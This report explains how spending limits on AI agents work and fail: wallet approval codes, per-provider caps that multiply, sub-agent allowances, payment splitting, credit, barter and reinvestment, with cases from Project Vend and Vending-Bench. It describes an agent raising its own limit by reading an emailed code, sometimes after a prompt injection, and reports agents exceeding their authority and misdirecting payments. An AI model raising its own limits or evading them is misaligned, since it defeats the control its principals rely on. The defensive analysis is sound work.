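As with cards, a limit on a wallet works only if the agent can't raise it. Circle emails the owner a one-time code before it changes a spending policy. This works if only the owner can read the email, but many agents have inbox access for their work. The architecture firm's agent, for example, learned about the subscription renewal from an email. If Circle's codes arrive in the same inbox, the agent can request a higher limit, read the code and confirm the change. An attacker could cause this with a prompt injection in an ordinary-looking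 invoice.

Circle warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the wallet's login codes. Anyone who can read that inbox can log in to the wallet and change its policies. Sending the codes to a separate account that the agent can't open would solve much of the problem.

Circle has published two different procedures for entering the code. In Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for agents, the person uses their own terminal to run the command that changes the limit. In another set, Circle tells the agent to run the command, ask the person for the code and pass it on. The person may then be asked for the code without seeing the limits the agent typed. Circle tells the agent to confirm the amounts with the person first, but an agent that has misunderstood them, or that an attacker controls, may get this step wrong. The person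 should run the command, or at least check the new limits before the agent spends anything.

Circle's reset command restores the default limit of 100 USDC a month, so resetting a 20 USDC monthly limit would raise it fivefold. To replace a limit, the owner has to reset it before setting the new one, and the agent might spend money in between. Circle advises owners to restore and verify their rules before the agent resumes spending.

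Coinbase also uses emailed codes to sign in. Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet* tells agents with email access that they can authenticate the wallet themselves, which is convenient for agents that work without supervision. The user sets the agent's limits in the wallet's interface, and being able to authenticate doesn't show that the agent can change them. But if the same sign-in opens that interface, an agent that can also control a browser might be able to reach the settings.

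In AWS's system, the role that configures payment sessions can't make payments, and AWS states that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. This protection fails if the agent gets both roles, which can happen when a developer stores both sets of credentials on the agent's machine, perhaps to save time during testing.

Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any change to its policy rules. If each approver misses one bad change in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are independent. But if the agent writes the explanation for a higher limit and both people rely on it, a misleading explanation can fool them both. The second approver also adds little protection if one person controls both accounts.

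In Wang's protocol, raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint, on the owner's device. The owner's key also signs a hash of the new policy, and the program that makes payments accepts only a policy that matches that hash. If the owner approves a $500 limit, the agent can't substitute $5,000 afterwards. An emailed code isn't tied to the amount unless the provider links them. The protection still depends on the owner reading the amount on the screen of a device that the agent can't control.

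## Dividing spending among accounts, providers and sub-agents

A spending limit applies only to the payments counted toward it. An agent that can pay through five accounts, each with a $100 monthly limit, can spend $500 a month without exceeding any of the limits. The same is true when spending is counted separately for each mandate, wallet, session or seller.

### Adding up separate limits

Suppose an agent has n accounts, each with a monthly limit of C, and let Sᵢ be what it has spent this month through account i. A payment of a through that account passes only when

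Sᵢ + a ≤ C.

Each Sᵢ can therefore reach C. No check compares the sum with anything, so the agent's total spending can reach

S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ = n × C.

If the limits differ, the maximum is their sum.

A shared limit on all the accounts lowers this maximum. If ten accounts with $100 limits all charge one card with a $250 limit, each payment has to pass both checks, and the agent can spend at most $250 instead of $1,000. To find the most an agent can spend, a principal has to trace each account to its source of money and add up only the limits that no other limit covers.

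### $100 for each provider

Stripe Projects lets a coding agent sign up for hosting, databases and other online services and pay for them through Stripe. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company that designed the underlying protocol with Stripe, announced it on 30 April. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, so an agent that uses twelve providers can spend $1,200 a month without exceeding any provider's limit.

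An ordinary web application might well need twelve providers. Hosting, a database, sign-in, email, search, analytics, error monitoring and an AI model can each come from a different company. Stripe offers more than 60 providers.

Stripe's main guide explains that a "global" spending limit is a default for each provider and not a shared budget, so a $100 global limit with three providers allows $300. The name makes that total easy to underestimate. Stripe's *projects billing* uses "global" for any limit that doesn't name a provider, and its example is a global cap of $50 a month, which many people would take to mean $50 altogether.

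The default spending limit for each provider may also vary. Kernel, which supplies web browsers for agents, warns that it is often $50, which is too little for Kernel's own $200-a-month plan. With a $50 limit at each of twelve providers, an agent could spend up to $600 in total.

The hosting company Render explains that the limits are separate because Stripe creates a separate payment token for each provider. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna announced a single view of spending across all providers. That view would show the owner afterwards that the agent had spent $900, but it wouldn't stop the next payment.

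Stripe advises owners to cap the total by giving each provider its own limit and making the limits add up to the budget. An owner with $100 might allow $50 for hosting, $30 for a database and $20 for email. But the agent can search Stripe's catalogue and add a fourth provider, which would get the global limit. If that were still $100, the agent could spend $200. The owner should lower the global limit as well. At $1, each new provider would add at most $1. Stripe also says that agents use the same commands as people, and one of those commands changes the limits, so the deployer should check that the agent can't run it.

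Some spending may fall outside these limits. Kernel says that customers who already have billing set up may keep using it after they link their account. Stripe's limit would presumably not cover those charges. Cloudflare also invites other platforms to take Stripe's role in the protocol. If a second platform had the same default limit, an agent using both could spend up to $2,400 a month across the twelve providers.

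### Reasons to keep limits separate

Banna presents per-provider limits as a way to stop an agent from spending its whole budget on one service. With only a single $1,200 limit for all services, a runaway job could spend the full amount on AI models and leave nothing for the database.

Fireblocks compares its separate wallet accounts for agents to corporate cards because each agent has its own limit and ledger. A company using these accounts still has to add up the limits, since 20 agents with limits of $50 a day can together spend $1,000 a day.

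Developers can also create separate counters by accident. A developer might start a second copy of an agent to finish a job sooner, and each copy might count spending against its own session limit. In its guide for programs that buy through x402, Base demonstrates limits per request and per session, then advises developers who move to real money to cap total spending "durably across processes". This requires a total that survives restarts and includes spending by every copy.

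A single large counter may not distinguish between agents. Khan notes that Amazon's cloud service for AI models can enforce a budget for a session but can't set separate budgets for the agents within it, or cap spending that includes other providers. A company that wants to limit each agent and also cap total spending across providers needs a counter for each agent and another that covers them all.

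### Copied and divided allowances

Agents can also multiply a limit by hiring other agents. Suppose an agent with $100 to spend gives parts of its task to four sub-agents. If it gives each of them a $100 limit, they can spend $400 between them. If each of the four then hires four more in the same way, the sixteen new agents can spend $1,600. If the first agent instead divides its allowance, say into four shares of $25, the total stays at $100.

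The total also stays fixed if all four sub-agents share one $100 limit, provided the counter that tracks their spending handles simultaneous requests correctly. No sub-agent then runs short while another has unused money, but one malfunctioning sub-agent can use up the whole limit.

When an agent divides its allowance among sub-agents, its own spending plus the allowances it hands out must not exceed the allowance it received. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps total use within the first agent's budget, however many retries there are. The proof starts with the agents that have no sub-agents and works upwards.

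Suppose the first agent has $100, spends $10 itself and gives its sub-agents $50, $25 and $15. The sub-agent with $50 spends $20 and gives two sub-agents of its own $15 each. Those two can't spend more than $15 each, so the three together can spend at most $20 + $15 + $15 = $50. All the agents together can then spend at most $10 + $50 + $25 + $15 = $100. The same argument holds with more layers of sub-agents, and a program can check the planned allowances before any agent starts work.

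In *Concordat*, when one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. It also does not create a sub-agent without a dollar limit if the parent has one, because a $100 limit on the parent would not cap spending if its sub-agent could spend any amount.

This subtraction caused the negative-amount bug mentioned earlier, because $100 − (−$50) = $150. Version 0.0.3, which had that bug, also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. The dollar limit still depends on the surrounding application to report each charge, because the library doesn't contain model prices. An agent with $1 left might therefore start a $3 job and stop only afterwards. Milad Sikaroudi, who wrote the library, tested whether agents obtained customers' consent but not whether budgets held, so the case for the budget rule depends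 on its logic.

Wang's protocol is stricter about who can create a sub-agent, because the human owner has to sign each sub-agent's policy. A sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment the sub-agent makes also counts against the parent.

### Allowances that only get smaller

Some systems prevent any sub-agent from getting a higher spending limit than its parent but don't add up the sub-agents' limits. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes signed permissions that agents pass to one another. In one example, a person authorises an agent to spend $5, that agent authorises an analyst to spend 50 cents, and the analyst authorises a helper to spend 10 cents. Anyone who checks the permissions can see that each amount is no larger than the one before.

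Prakash states that these amounts are limits on each permission, not running balances. The first agent could give each of 20 analysts a valid permission to spend 50 cents, allowing them to spend $10 in total. The software that runs the agents has to enforce the total. The system rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, such as attempts to use forged or expired permissions, but none of the attacks combined several valid permissions to exceed the original $5.

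A system that divides allowances correctly can still overspend if it measures spending too late. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tested a token budget divided among three agents that researched a topic, analysed it and wrote a report. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total in 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. An agent that paid for a service only after using it could exceed a dollar allowance in the same way.

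Khan's software instead tries to prevent the programming mistake that lets a sub-agent's allowance count twice. It is written in Rust, a language that can stop a program from using a value after giving it away. If a developer writes code that gives a sub-agent $25 and then spends the same $25, the code won't compile. A properly locked Python counter did just as well in Khan's experiments, so the benefit is that the software protects against developers' forgetfulness. None of the 21 agent projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, so few developers could use the software today. Its guarantee also covers only one running program.

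### Lost replies and broken connections

Dividing an allowance is harder when the agents run on different machines. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a correctly divided allowance can still lead to overspending.

Suppose agents A and B have $50 each. B spends its $50. A sends a $50 payment, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the controlling program treats A as failed and returns its $50 to the common budget. B then receives that $50 and spends it. If A's original payment then goes through, the agents have spent $150 of a $100 budget, even though every division of the budget was correct.

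The remedy is to keep A's $50 out of use until somebody knows what happened to it. Zhu and Wang sort the whole budget into six amounts that must always add up to the sum the principal issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money in transit is moving between agents. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that an agent is about to send, and committed money has been spent. Quarantined money belongs to a payment whose outcome is unknown. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes the money off as forfeited and doesn't reuse it.

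In the example, B's $50 is committed and A's $50 is quarantined, so no money is available and B's second payment fails. If the seller later proves that it never took A's payment, A's $50 becomes available again. The principal may permanently lose the use of some money, but the agents can't spend it twice.

The same bookkeeping works when two agents hire the same sub-agent. If both assign it the same $20, it has $20 to spend, not $40.

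Suppose two offices share a $100 budget and lose contact. Neither can tell how much the other has spent, and no bookkeeping can solve this. If one office approves a $100 payment, total spending may reach $200, but if it refuses, it may block a payment that was within the budget. Zhu and Wang prove that each office can keep paying safely only from money set aside for it alone. With $50 each, both can keep paying during the outage, though neither can make a $60 payment.

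Their method depends on a gateway that checks every payment and recognises repeated requests, so it doesn't cover payments that bypass the gateway. They tested it with model-checking software, which explores many possible orders of events, and by crashing programs that shared a small budget. They didn't test it with hosted AI models or in a working business.

| System | What a sub-agent receives | Most that four sub-agents can spend from $100 |
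|---|---|---|
| Prakash | A permission no larger than its parent's | $400, unless other software keeps a total |
| *Concordat* | A share subtracted from its parent's budget | $100, if the application reports every cost in time |
| Ye and Tan | A share, with all shares adding up to no more than the budget | $100, plus any overrun before the system stops an agent |
| Wang | A share, with each payment also counted against its parent | $100 |
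| Zhu and Wang | Money that no other agent can use | $100, even if replies get lost |

### Dividing payments to avoid a limit

In all these cases, an agent can exceed the intended total without anyone trying to. A person or an agent can also split payments deliberately to avoid a limit, and the counters may record the same amounts either way.

This difficulty arises in US law with cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A restaurant that deposits $6,000 of takings on Monday and another $6,000 on Tuesday has done nothing wrong. But someone who splits $12,000 in cash into the same two deposits to keep the bank from filing a report commits a crime called structuring.

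They differ in purpose. The law, 31 U.S.C. 5324, applies to acts done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements (GovInfo, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The law firm Combs Waterkotte points out that the money itself can be lawful.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. In response, Congress removed the word the Court had relied on. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report, according to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*.

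According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as those involving a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. Convictions seem to be rare. TRAC's public collection of federal enforcement records lists four under this section for fiscal year 2026. That count doesn't measure how often people structure deposits, since some are never caught and prosecutors may charge others with a different crime.

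Purpose is hard to prove without records that connect the deposits. Banks must add together same-day cash deposits that they know are by or for the same person. They also report suspicious activity to the Treasury, where investigators can compare reports from different banks.

US government agencies have a similar rule for the payment cards they give to staff. Employees can usually make purchases below a set threshold without comparing suppliers, but they aren't allowed to split a larger purchase to stay below it. Auditors look for signs of splitting, such as several payments by one cardholder to one supplier within a few days. They then have to check the orders, because an office that bought a printer on Monday may have discovered on Wednesday that it needed another.

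A rule about purpose is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a person. Suppose an agent reaches its $100 limit with one hosting company and buys more hosting from a second. It may be working around the limit or just finishing its task with the next supplier on the list, and the payment records can't show which. The agent's instructions and logs may help, but a model's stated reasons don't always explain why it acted. A person's purpose is easier to judge when they open a second account for an agent the day after their employer's limit blocked spending from the first.

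A principal can avoid much of this difficulty by stating one total for all accounts. If the instruction is "$100 a month for hosting, from any supplier", an agent that spends $150 has broken it, whatever its reasons. The principal still needs records from both suppliers to detect the overspending.

The cash rule also differs from a spending cap because a bank reports deposits over $10,000 but can still accept them. A similar rule could work for agents. Several providers could send their charges to the principal, who would get a warning once the month's total passed $1,000. This would be much simpler than a shared limit because the records could arrive a day late. But it wouldn't stop any payment, and an agent can spend a great deal in a day.

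### One total for each principal

Refusing payments that would exceed a combined limit requires knowing the total spent at the moment of each payment. A principal can often arrange this without the cooperation of the twelve providers by having every account draw on one card with a monthly limit, or on one prepaid balance. The card issuer or wallet then tracks the total. This works only for accounts that the principal knows about and controls.

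If the accounts draw on different sources of money, the firms behind them need a shared counter. In the simplest design, each firm asks the counter for approval before every payment. This keeps the total exact, but a firm that can't reach the counter can't safely approve any payments.

The firms could instead hold shares of the total, as the two offices did, and ask for more when they need it. Suppose a principal has a $100 limit and twelve providers. The counter gives each provider $5 and keeps the remaining $40 in reserve. Each provider can approve small payments immediately. If the agent wants to spend $30 with one of them, that provider asks for another $25 from the reserve.

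A $50 purchase would fail at first even if the agent had spent nothing, because the provider's $5 and the $40 reserve come to only $45. The counter would have to take back unused money from another provider, after checking that no payment was still using it. Larger shares mean fewer requests to the counter, but they leave more money with providers that don't need it.

### Knowing whose agent is paying

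Whoever runs the shared counter also has to know that the twelve accounts belong to one principal. Within Stripe Projects, Stripe already vouches for the user's identity when an agent opens an account with a provider. But another payment company may have a different email address for the same person, or only the name of their business.

Several proposals would identify the person or firm behind an agent. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a company, Acme, that registers its agent under its own organisational ID. A signed record names Jane as the person who authorised the agent, lists approved suppliers and sets limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice, but Jane must separately approve a $50,000 payment it proposes to a new supplier. Her approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for later payments. If every provider received Acme's ID with each payment, a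 shared counter could total Acme's spending across providers.

Prakash surveys other proposals. One draft internet standard links an agent's identity to its owner's, but it works only between two parties, not along a longer chain of agents. Another draft carries the original principal's identity from one service to the next, but only among services that already trust the same authority. Prakash rates his own system highest, so the ratings aren't independent, but the system does show how a chain could work. Each permission can be traced back through every agent to the person who signed the first one, so a counter could group payments by that person.

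Limiting a principal's total spending requires an identity that is hard to obtain twice, such as one based on a passport check or a company register. In Prakash's system, a short-lived sub-agent can use a newly created key as its identity, with no registration. That suits a helper that exists for five minutes, but if each key had its own $100 limit, every new helper would add another $100. Even the identity at the start of the chain can be a web domain, and one person can own many domains. Using a company register still leaves open whether a firm with ten subsidiaries counts as one principal or eleven.

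Many services that agents use don't check who is calling them. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, and none of them required callers to authenticate. The protocol those servers use includes a standard way to authenticate callers, but it is optional.

### What a shared total would cost

Whoever kept the shared counter would learn a lot about people's spending. The counter needs only an identity and an amount, so firms could leave out what the agent bought. But the request shows which firm is asking, and a payment to a clinic or a law firm can be revealing without any details. One safeguard is to give each provider a different number for the same customer, which only the keeper of the counter could match. Providers then couldn't compare their records, but a leak from the keeper would expose customers' spending across all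 providers.

A company that kept the total would also gain power over its competitors. If Stripe kept it, a rival payment company would have to tell Stripe about each sale and wait for permission to complete it. Stripe could see which customers were moving to the rival, and the rival could lose a sale if Stripe replied slowly. An independent body would have less reason to abuse this position, but somebody would have to pay for it, and small firms might find it expensive to connect. The total would still be incomplete if some firms stayed out. Firms competing for customers who want high limits have a reason to stay out unless the law requires banks and wallet firms to take part.

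Checking a central counter before each payment also takes time, which matters most for very small purchases. At the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, one request to the counter for a $5 share would cover about 90 payments, while a separate check for each might not be worth the delay.

If the spending counter treated two people with the same name as one principal, one person's agent could use up the other's limit, and the other person might not learn why their payments were failing. If it treated one person as two, that person's agents could spend twice the limit. Stricter identity checks reduce both errors, but they exclude people who lack the right documents and add work for someone who only wants an agent to renew a $240 subscription.

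## Credit, earnings and barter

Even a counter shared by every bank and wallet provider would record only payments. An agent can also buy on credit, spend money it has earned, or barter. All three are ordinary and lawful, and each can let an agent obtain far more than its spending limit seems to allow.

### A free trial that costs $360

Suppose an agent with a $100 monthly limit signs its principal up for a software service. The first month is free, but the contract commits the principal to pay $30 a month for a year after that. The counter records $0 at signup, even though the principal owes $360.

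The agent could accept 40 such offers in an afternoon. The principal would then owe $14,400, but the counter would still show $0. The first charges, a month later, would total $1,200. The issuer would approve three of them, totaling $90, and decline the other 37 because they would exceed the limit.

Declining a charge doesn't cancel the contract behind it, and the agent has already had a month's use of 40 services. The sellers can cut off service, add late fees or pass the debt to a collector. They may not recover the full $14,400, since consumer law often lets people cancel subscriptions and some sellers won't pursue a $360 debt. But how much they can recover depends on the contracts and the law, not on the spending limit.

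### Usage bills, instalments and loans

A service that bills after use can let an agent run up a debt larger than its card limit. Suppose an agent rents computing power at $4 an hour, uses 200 hours, and has the monthly bill sent to a card with a $500 limit. The issuer declines the $800 charge, but the agent already has the results and the principal still owes the money. Prepaid credit or a usage limit at the computing provider would work better. With a usage limit, the provider can switch the machines off when charges reach $500.

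Pay-later plans get round a per-transaction limit because the issuer compares the limit with each instalment, not the full price. If a shop sells a $400 graphics card for four monthly payments of $100, an agent limited to $100 per payment can buy it and receive it after the first payment. A $100 monthly limit would also allow all four payments, although the agent could buy nothing else with that payment card until the plan ended.

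An agent with assets can borrow against them. Lending programs on blockchains accept one token as security for a loan of another, so an agent might deposit $1,000 of ether and borrow 500 USDC. A limit that counts only stablecoins, as Circle's does, does not cover the ether deposit, and the loan is incoming money, not spending. The loan also refills a prepaid balance that the owner may have relied on as the cap. If the price of ether falls far enough, the program sells the deposit to cover the loan, and the owner's loss is usually limited to the ether.

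Agents seem to rarely borrow this way. Jin and colleagues examined 87,359 transactions from wallets linked to agent services and identified 373 calls to lending programs, or 0.43%. Some of those calls may have been deposits or repayments rather than loans. But the researchers couldn't classify 52% of the transactions, so the true share could be higher.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes loans for agents that have no assets. An agent would build a public score from its completed work and pledge it as security, so that a default would damage its reputation. This could work while the reputation is worth more to the agent than the loan. It would work less well for an agent that is about to shut down, or one that has several identities and can sacrifice one. The paper describes a design and reports no such loans.

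### Who owes the money

An AI agent can't owe money because, as Xu notes, it has no legal status of its own and nobody can sue it. Any debt therefore falls on a person or a firm, usually the one the agent was acting for.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The act dates from 1999, when automated ordering was much simpler, so courts may still have to decide what happens when an agent accepts terms its principal would never have agreed to. If the architecture firm's agent commits it to a five-year software contract, the firm may argue that the bookkeeper had no authority to buy more than a year at a time, and the vendor may answer that the firm let the agent place orders in its name.

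The obligations of a business run by an AI agent can exceed the agent's budget. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, the agent managing it, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent totals $270,000 over the full term, or 2.7 times Luna's budget. Because Andon Labs signed the lease, it owes the rent even if Luna's money runs out.

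Luna also interviewed and chose the shop's staff. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The company therefore owes their wages.

An agent can also offer someone a job without authorisation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked them to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius backed down. No money had moved, so no spending limit could have stopped the offer.

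### Counting commitments

A limit could count a commitment when the agent makes it. Let P be what the agent has paid, O what the principal still owes under earlier agreements, and v the most that a new agreement could cost. The agent may accept the agreement only if

P + O + v ≤ C.

With a $1,000 lifetime limit, the agent could accept the first two trials, which would bring the total to $720, but not the third, which would bring it to $1,080. When a $30 payment falls due, P rises by $30 and O falls by $30, so the same money isn't counted twice.

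Governments have long counted commitments, as well as payments, against their budgets. The US Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit or spend more money than Congress has provided. Many cities and companies deduct a purchase order from a department's budget when they issue it, before any bill arrives. Circle's wallets similarly count a token allowance in full against the spending limit as soon as the agent grants it.

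Limits on future debts are hard to enforce through a payment system. When an agent starts a free trial, the card issuer may receive a request for $0 or $1 to check that the card works, but not the terms, which the agent may accept by ticking a box or replying to an email. A program to detect such agreements would have to read every page and message, probably with a language model, and could miss a clause in the small print. It is simpler for the principal to require a person to sign anything that creates a future debt, and to tell regular suppliers about this rule.

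Some agreements have no maximum cost. In Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed months earlier. Seymour Cash, a second agent acting as the shop's chief executive, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference. It would have owed $140 at $1 a pound and $540 at $2. Another employee then told the agents about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. A counter of commitments would have to reject any such contract, because v has no upper bound.

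Counting commitments in full can also make a business impossible to run. Luna's lease would have used up the whole $100,000 budget before the shop opened. A principal can soften the rule by counting only the cost of leaving each contract. A subscription with a one-month notice period would then count as $30 instead of $360, although somebody has to remember to cancel it.

### Limits on outflow and on net loss

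An ordinary lifetime limit is an outflow cap, because it counts everything the agent pays out. A net-loss cap subtracts E, everything the agent has earned or received from sales, so a new payment of a passes only if

P + a − E ≤ C.

Suppose an agent starts with $100, buys goods, sells them for 5% more and puts everything into the next round.

| Round | Pays for goods | Total paid out | Paid out minus earlier sales | Holds after selling |
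|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100 | $105.00 |
| 2 | $105.00 | $205.00 | $100 | $110.25 |
| 3 | $110.25 | $315.25 | $100 | $115.76 |
| 8 | $140.71 | $954.91 | $100 | $147.75 |
| 9 | $147.75 | $1,102.66 | $100 | $155.13 |

A $1,000 outflow cap stops the agent after eight full rounds, when it holds $147.75. Even a $100 net-loss cap never stops it, because its net outlay is exactly $100 at the start of every round. After 100 rounds it would hold about $13,150.

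In this example the agent earns five cents on each dollar it pays out, so a lifetime outflow cap of $1,000 also limits its profit to $50. If the cap were $1,000 a month, the agent could make at most $50 a month however much it had saved, so its wealth would not compound. But the profit limit depends on the margin. An agent that doubled its money in each round could make $1,000 under the lifetime cap, and an agent that sold its own writing might pay out almost nothing and earn any amount.

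A net-loss cap suits a principal who wants a business to grow and is willing to lose $100. It does little for someone worried about what the agent might acquire, because a successful agent can spend more after every sale. An outflow cap prevents this but will also halt a profitable business, perhaps in its busiest week.

### Sweeping earnings

The principal can instead have earnings sent to an account that the agent can't use. If the agent earns $5 per round on $100 and the principal takes the $5 each time, then after 100 rounds the agent still has $100 and the principal has collected $500. An agent that needs more money for a large order has to ask, which gives the principal a chance to review the order.

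This works only if customers pay into the right account. Anthropic reports that in the first phase of Project Vend, the agent Claudius for a time told customers to send money to a Venmo account it had made up. An agent could also divert earnings deliberately by giving customers the address of a wallet whose keys it holds. To prevent this, the principal can control the checkout page or create the payment links, and compare the agent's sales records with the money received.

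Sweeping also misses earnings that aren't money. A supplier might give the agent store credit or a discount on future orders, and an automatic transfer between bank accounts can't collect either.

### Project Vend

Reinvestment is a danger only if agents can earn money in practice. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this with the office shop, and Anthropic has published reports on two phases. Claudius was told to make a profit, so the project tests whether an agent can earn money, not whether it would try unprompted.

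In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. It searched for products, set prices and talked to customers. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

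For the second phase, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company also gave it a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost, and had it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The sums remained small, and Seymour Cash reported in one message $408.75 of sales in a day and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

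The second phase doesn't show how an agent behaves with free access to its earnings, because Claudius couldn't make payments and a person checked every purchase. The agents were also generous with the shop's money. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused and doubled the number of store credits, which are debts the shop owes to customers.

Hostile customers were harder to deal with. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock. It also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

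The office business seems to have improved since then. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company now offers the software to others.

### A shop on the high street

Luna's shop, which opened in April 2026, is a harder test because it sells to passers-by and pays wages. After five months, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. A reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and said the shop's revenue was far below the cost of the AI.

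The remaining balance probably understates the loss. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, and the AI cost another $20,000. If sales went back into the budget, the shop spent a little under $60,000, which would leave only about $2,500 for five months of wages and stock. Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs from other funds. The budget therefore limits only the spending that the company chooses to charge to it.

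Early results from such shops can mislead. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reported growing revenue thirteen days after the shop opened. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a similarly cheerful account of the company's AI-run café in Stockholm two weeks after it started. Curiosity brings people into a new AI-run shop, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they will come back.

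### Vending-Bench

Agents do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, one simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the model misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

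The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,514.70, or 31 times the starting money. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,181.87, and the model in tenth place had $7,343.21. The best score has risen by about $822 a month as companies release new models. Epoch AI also lists these results but takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so its list doesn't confirm them independently.

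A $1,000 lifetime cap on outflows would have made the top score of $15,514.70 practically impossible. The site fee is $730 a year, which would leave $270 for stock. To reach that score, the agent would have to sell the stock for about $16,000, or 59 times what it paid. A $500 net-loss cap would not have blocked any payments, because the agent could only spend its first $500 and what it had earned.

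These results are good evidence that a model can keep track of a business through thousands of messages, and that the best models bargain well. They are much weaker evidence of how fast an agent could accumulate real money. The score leaves out the cost of running the model, which in Luna's case was equivalent to all the revenue. The number of people who buy a drink is calculated from factors such as the weather and the price, and real customers may behave differently. There are also no employees to manage, and nobody tries to talk the agent out of its stock, as the reporters did.

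The simulated agent can only keep its money or buy more snacks, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would use its profits to buy computing power or hire people. That possibility is the concern behind limits on resource acquisition.

Few agents can have earned much from x402 payments between programs in the month that Jin and colleagues studied. The 84,314 sellers earned an average of $7.58 each. A few may have earned much more, and many may be ordinary companies rather than agents.

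### Agents that hold and invest money

Some products now give an agent an account of its own. Wirex, a payments company, has launched an agent called Navoka with its own bank account number, debit card and stablecoin wallets, according to The Paypers. It is available by invitation. Navoka can hold dollars, euros and pounds, trade bitcoin and other digital assets, and regularly buy stocks from a list the user chooses, up to a monthly cap.

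A monthly cap on stock purchases limits how much new money goes in, not how much the holdings are worth. An agent that buys $200 of stock a month has put in $2,400 after a year, and the stock may be worth $1,800 or $3,500. If the agent can sell the stock and spend the proceeds, the owner needs a second limit on money leaving the account. Wirex says agents can't change their own rules and any payment outside those rules waits for the user's approval. But it describes checking the spending limits when the agent uses the card, so a careful owner would test whether they also apply to bank transfers and stablecoin payments.

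Navoka can also decline a card charge for a subscription that the user no longer wants. The user should still cancel the subscription, since they may otherwise owe the money.

Andon Labs goes further with Pion, a research preview in which people hand a whole business to agents that can use email, a phone and banking. Xu proposes going further still, with agents that earn cryptocurrency and use it to pay for their own computing power and electricity, without using a person's bank account. If such an agent also held its own keys, no firm could cap its spending or sweep its earnings. Xu presents this as a future aim, and the earnings described above suggest that few agents could pay their own bills today.

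### Barter

Suppose an agent with a $100 spending limit has a dataset that another firm wants, and the firm has $5,000 of computing credits that it won't use before they expire. The agent can swap the dataset for the credits despite its limit, because no payment system receives a request and the agent's recorded spending stays at $0.

Agents could barter services in the same way, or promise work next month in return for data today. These trades have no agreed price that a program could compare with a spending limit beforehand. People do value barter for other purposes. US tax law, for example, treats what a business receives in barter as income at its fair market value, but someone works out that value after the trade, often with some argument.

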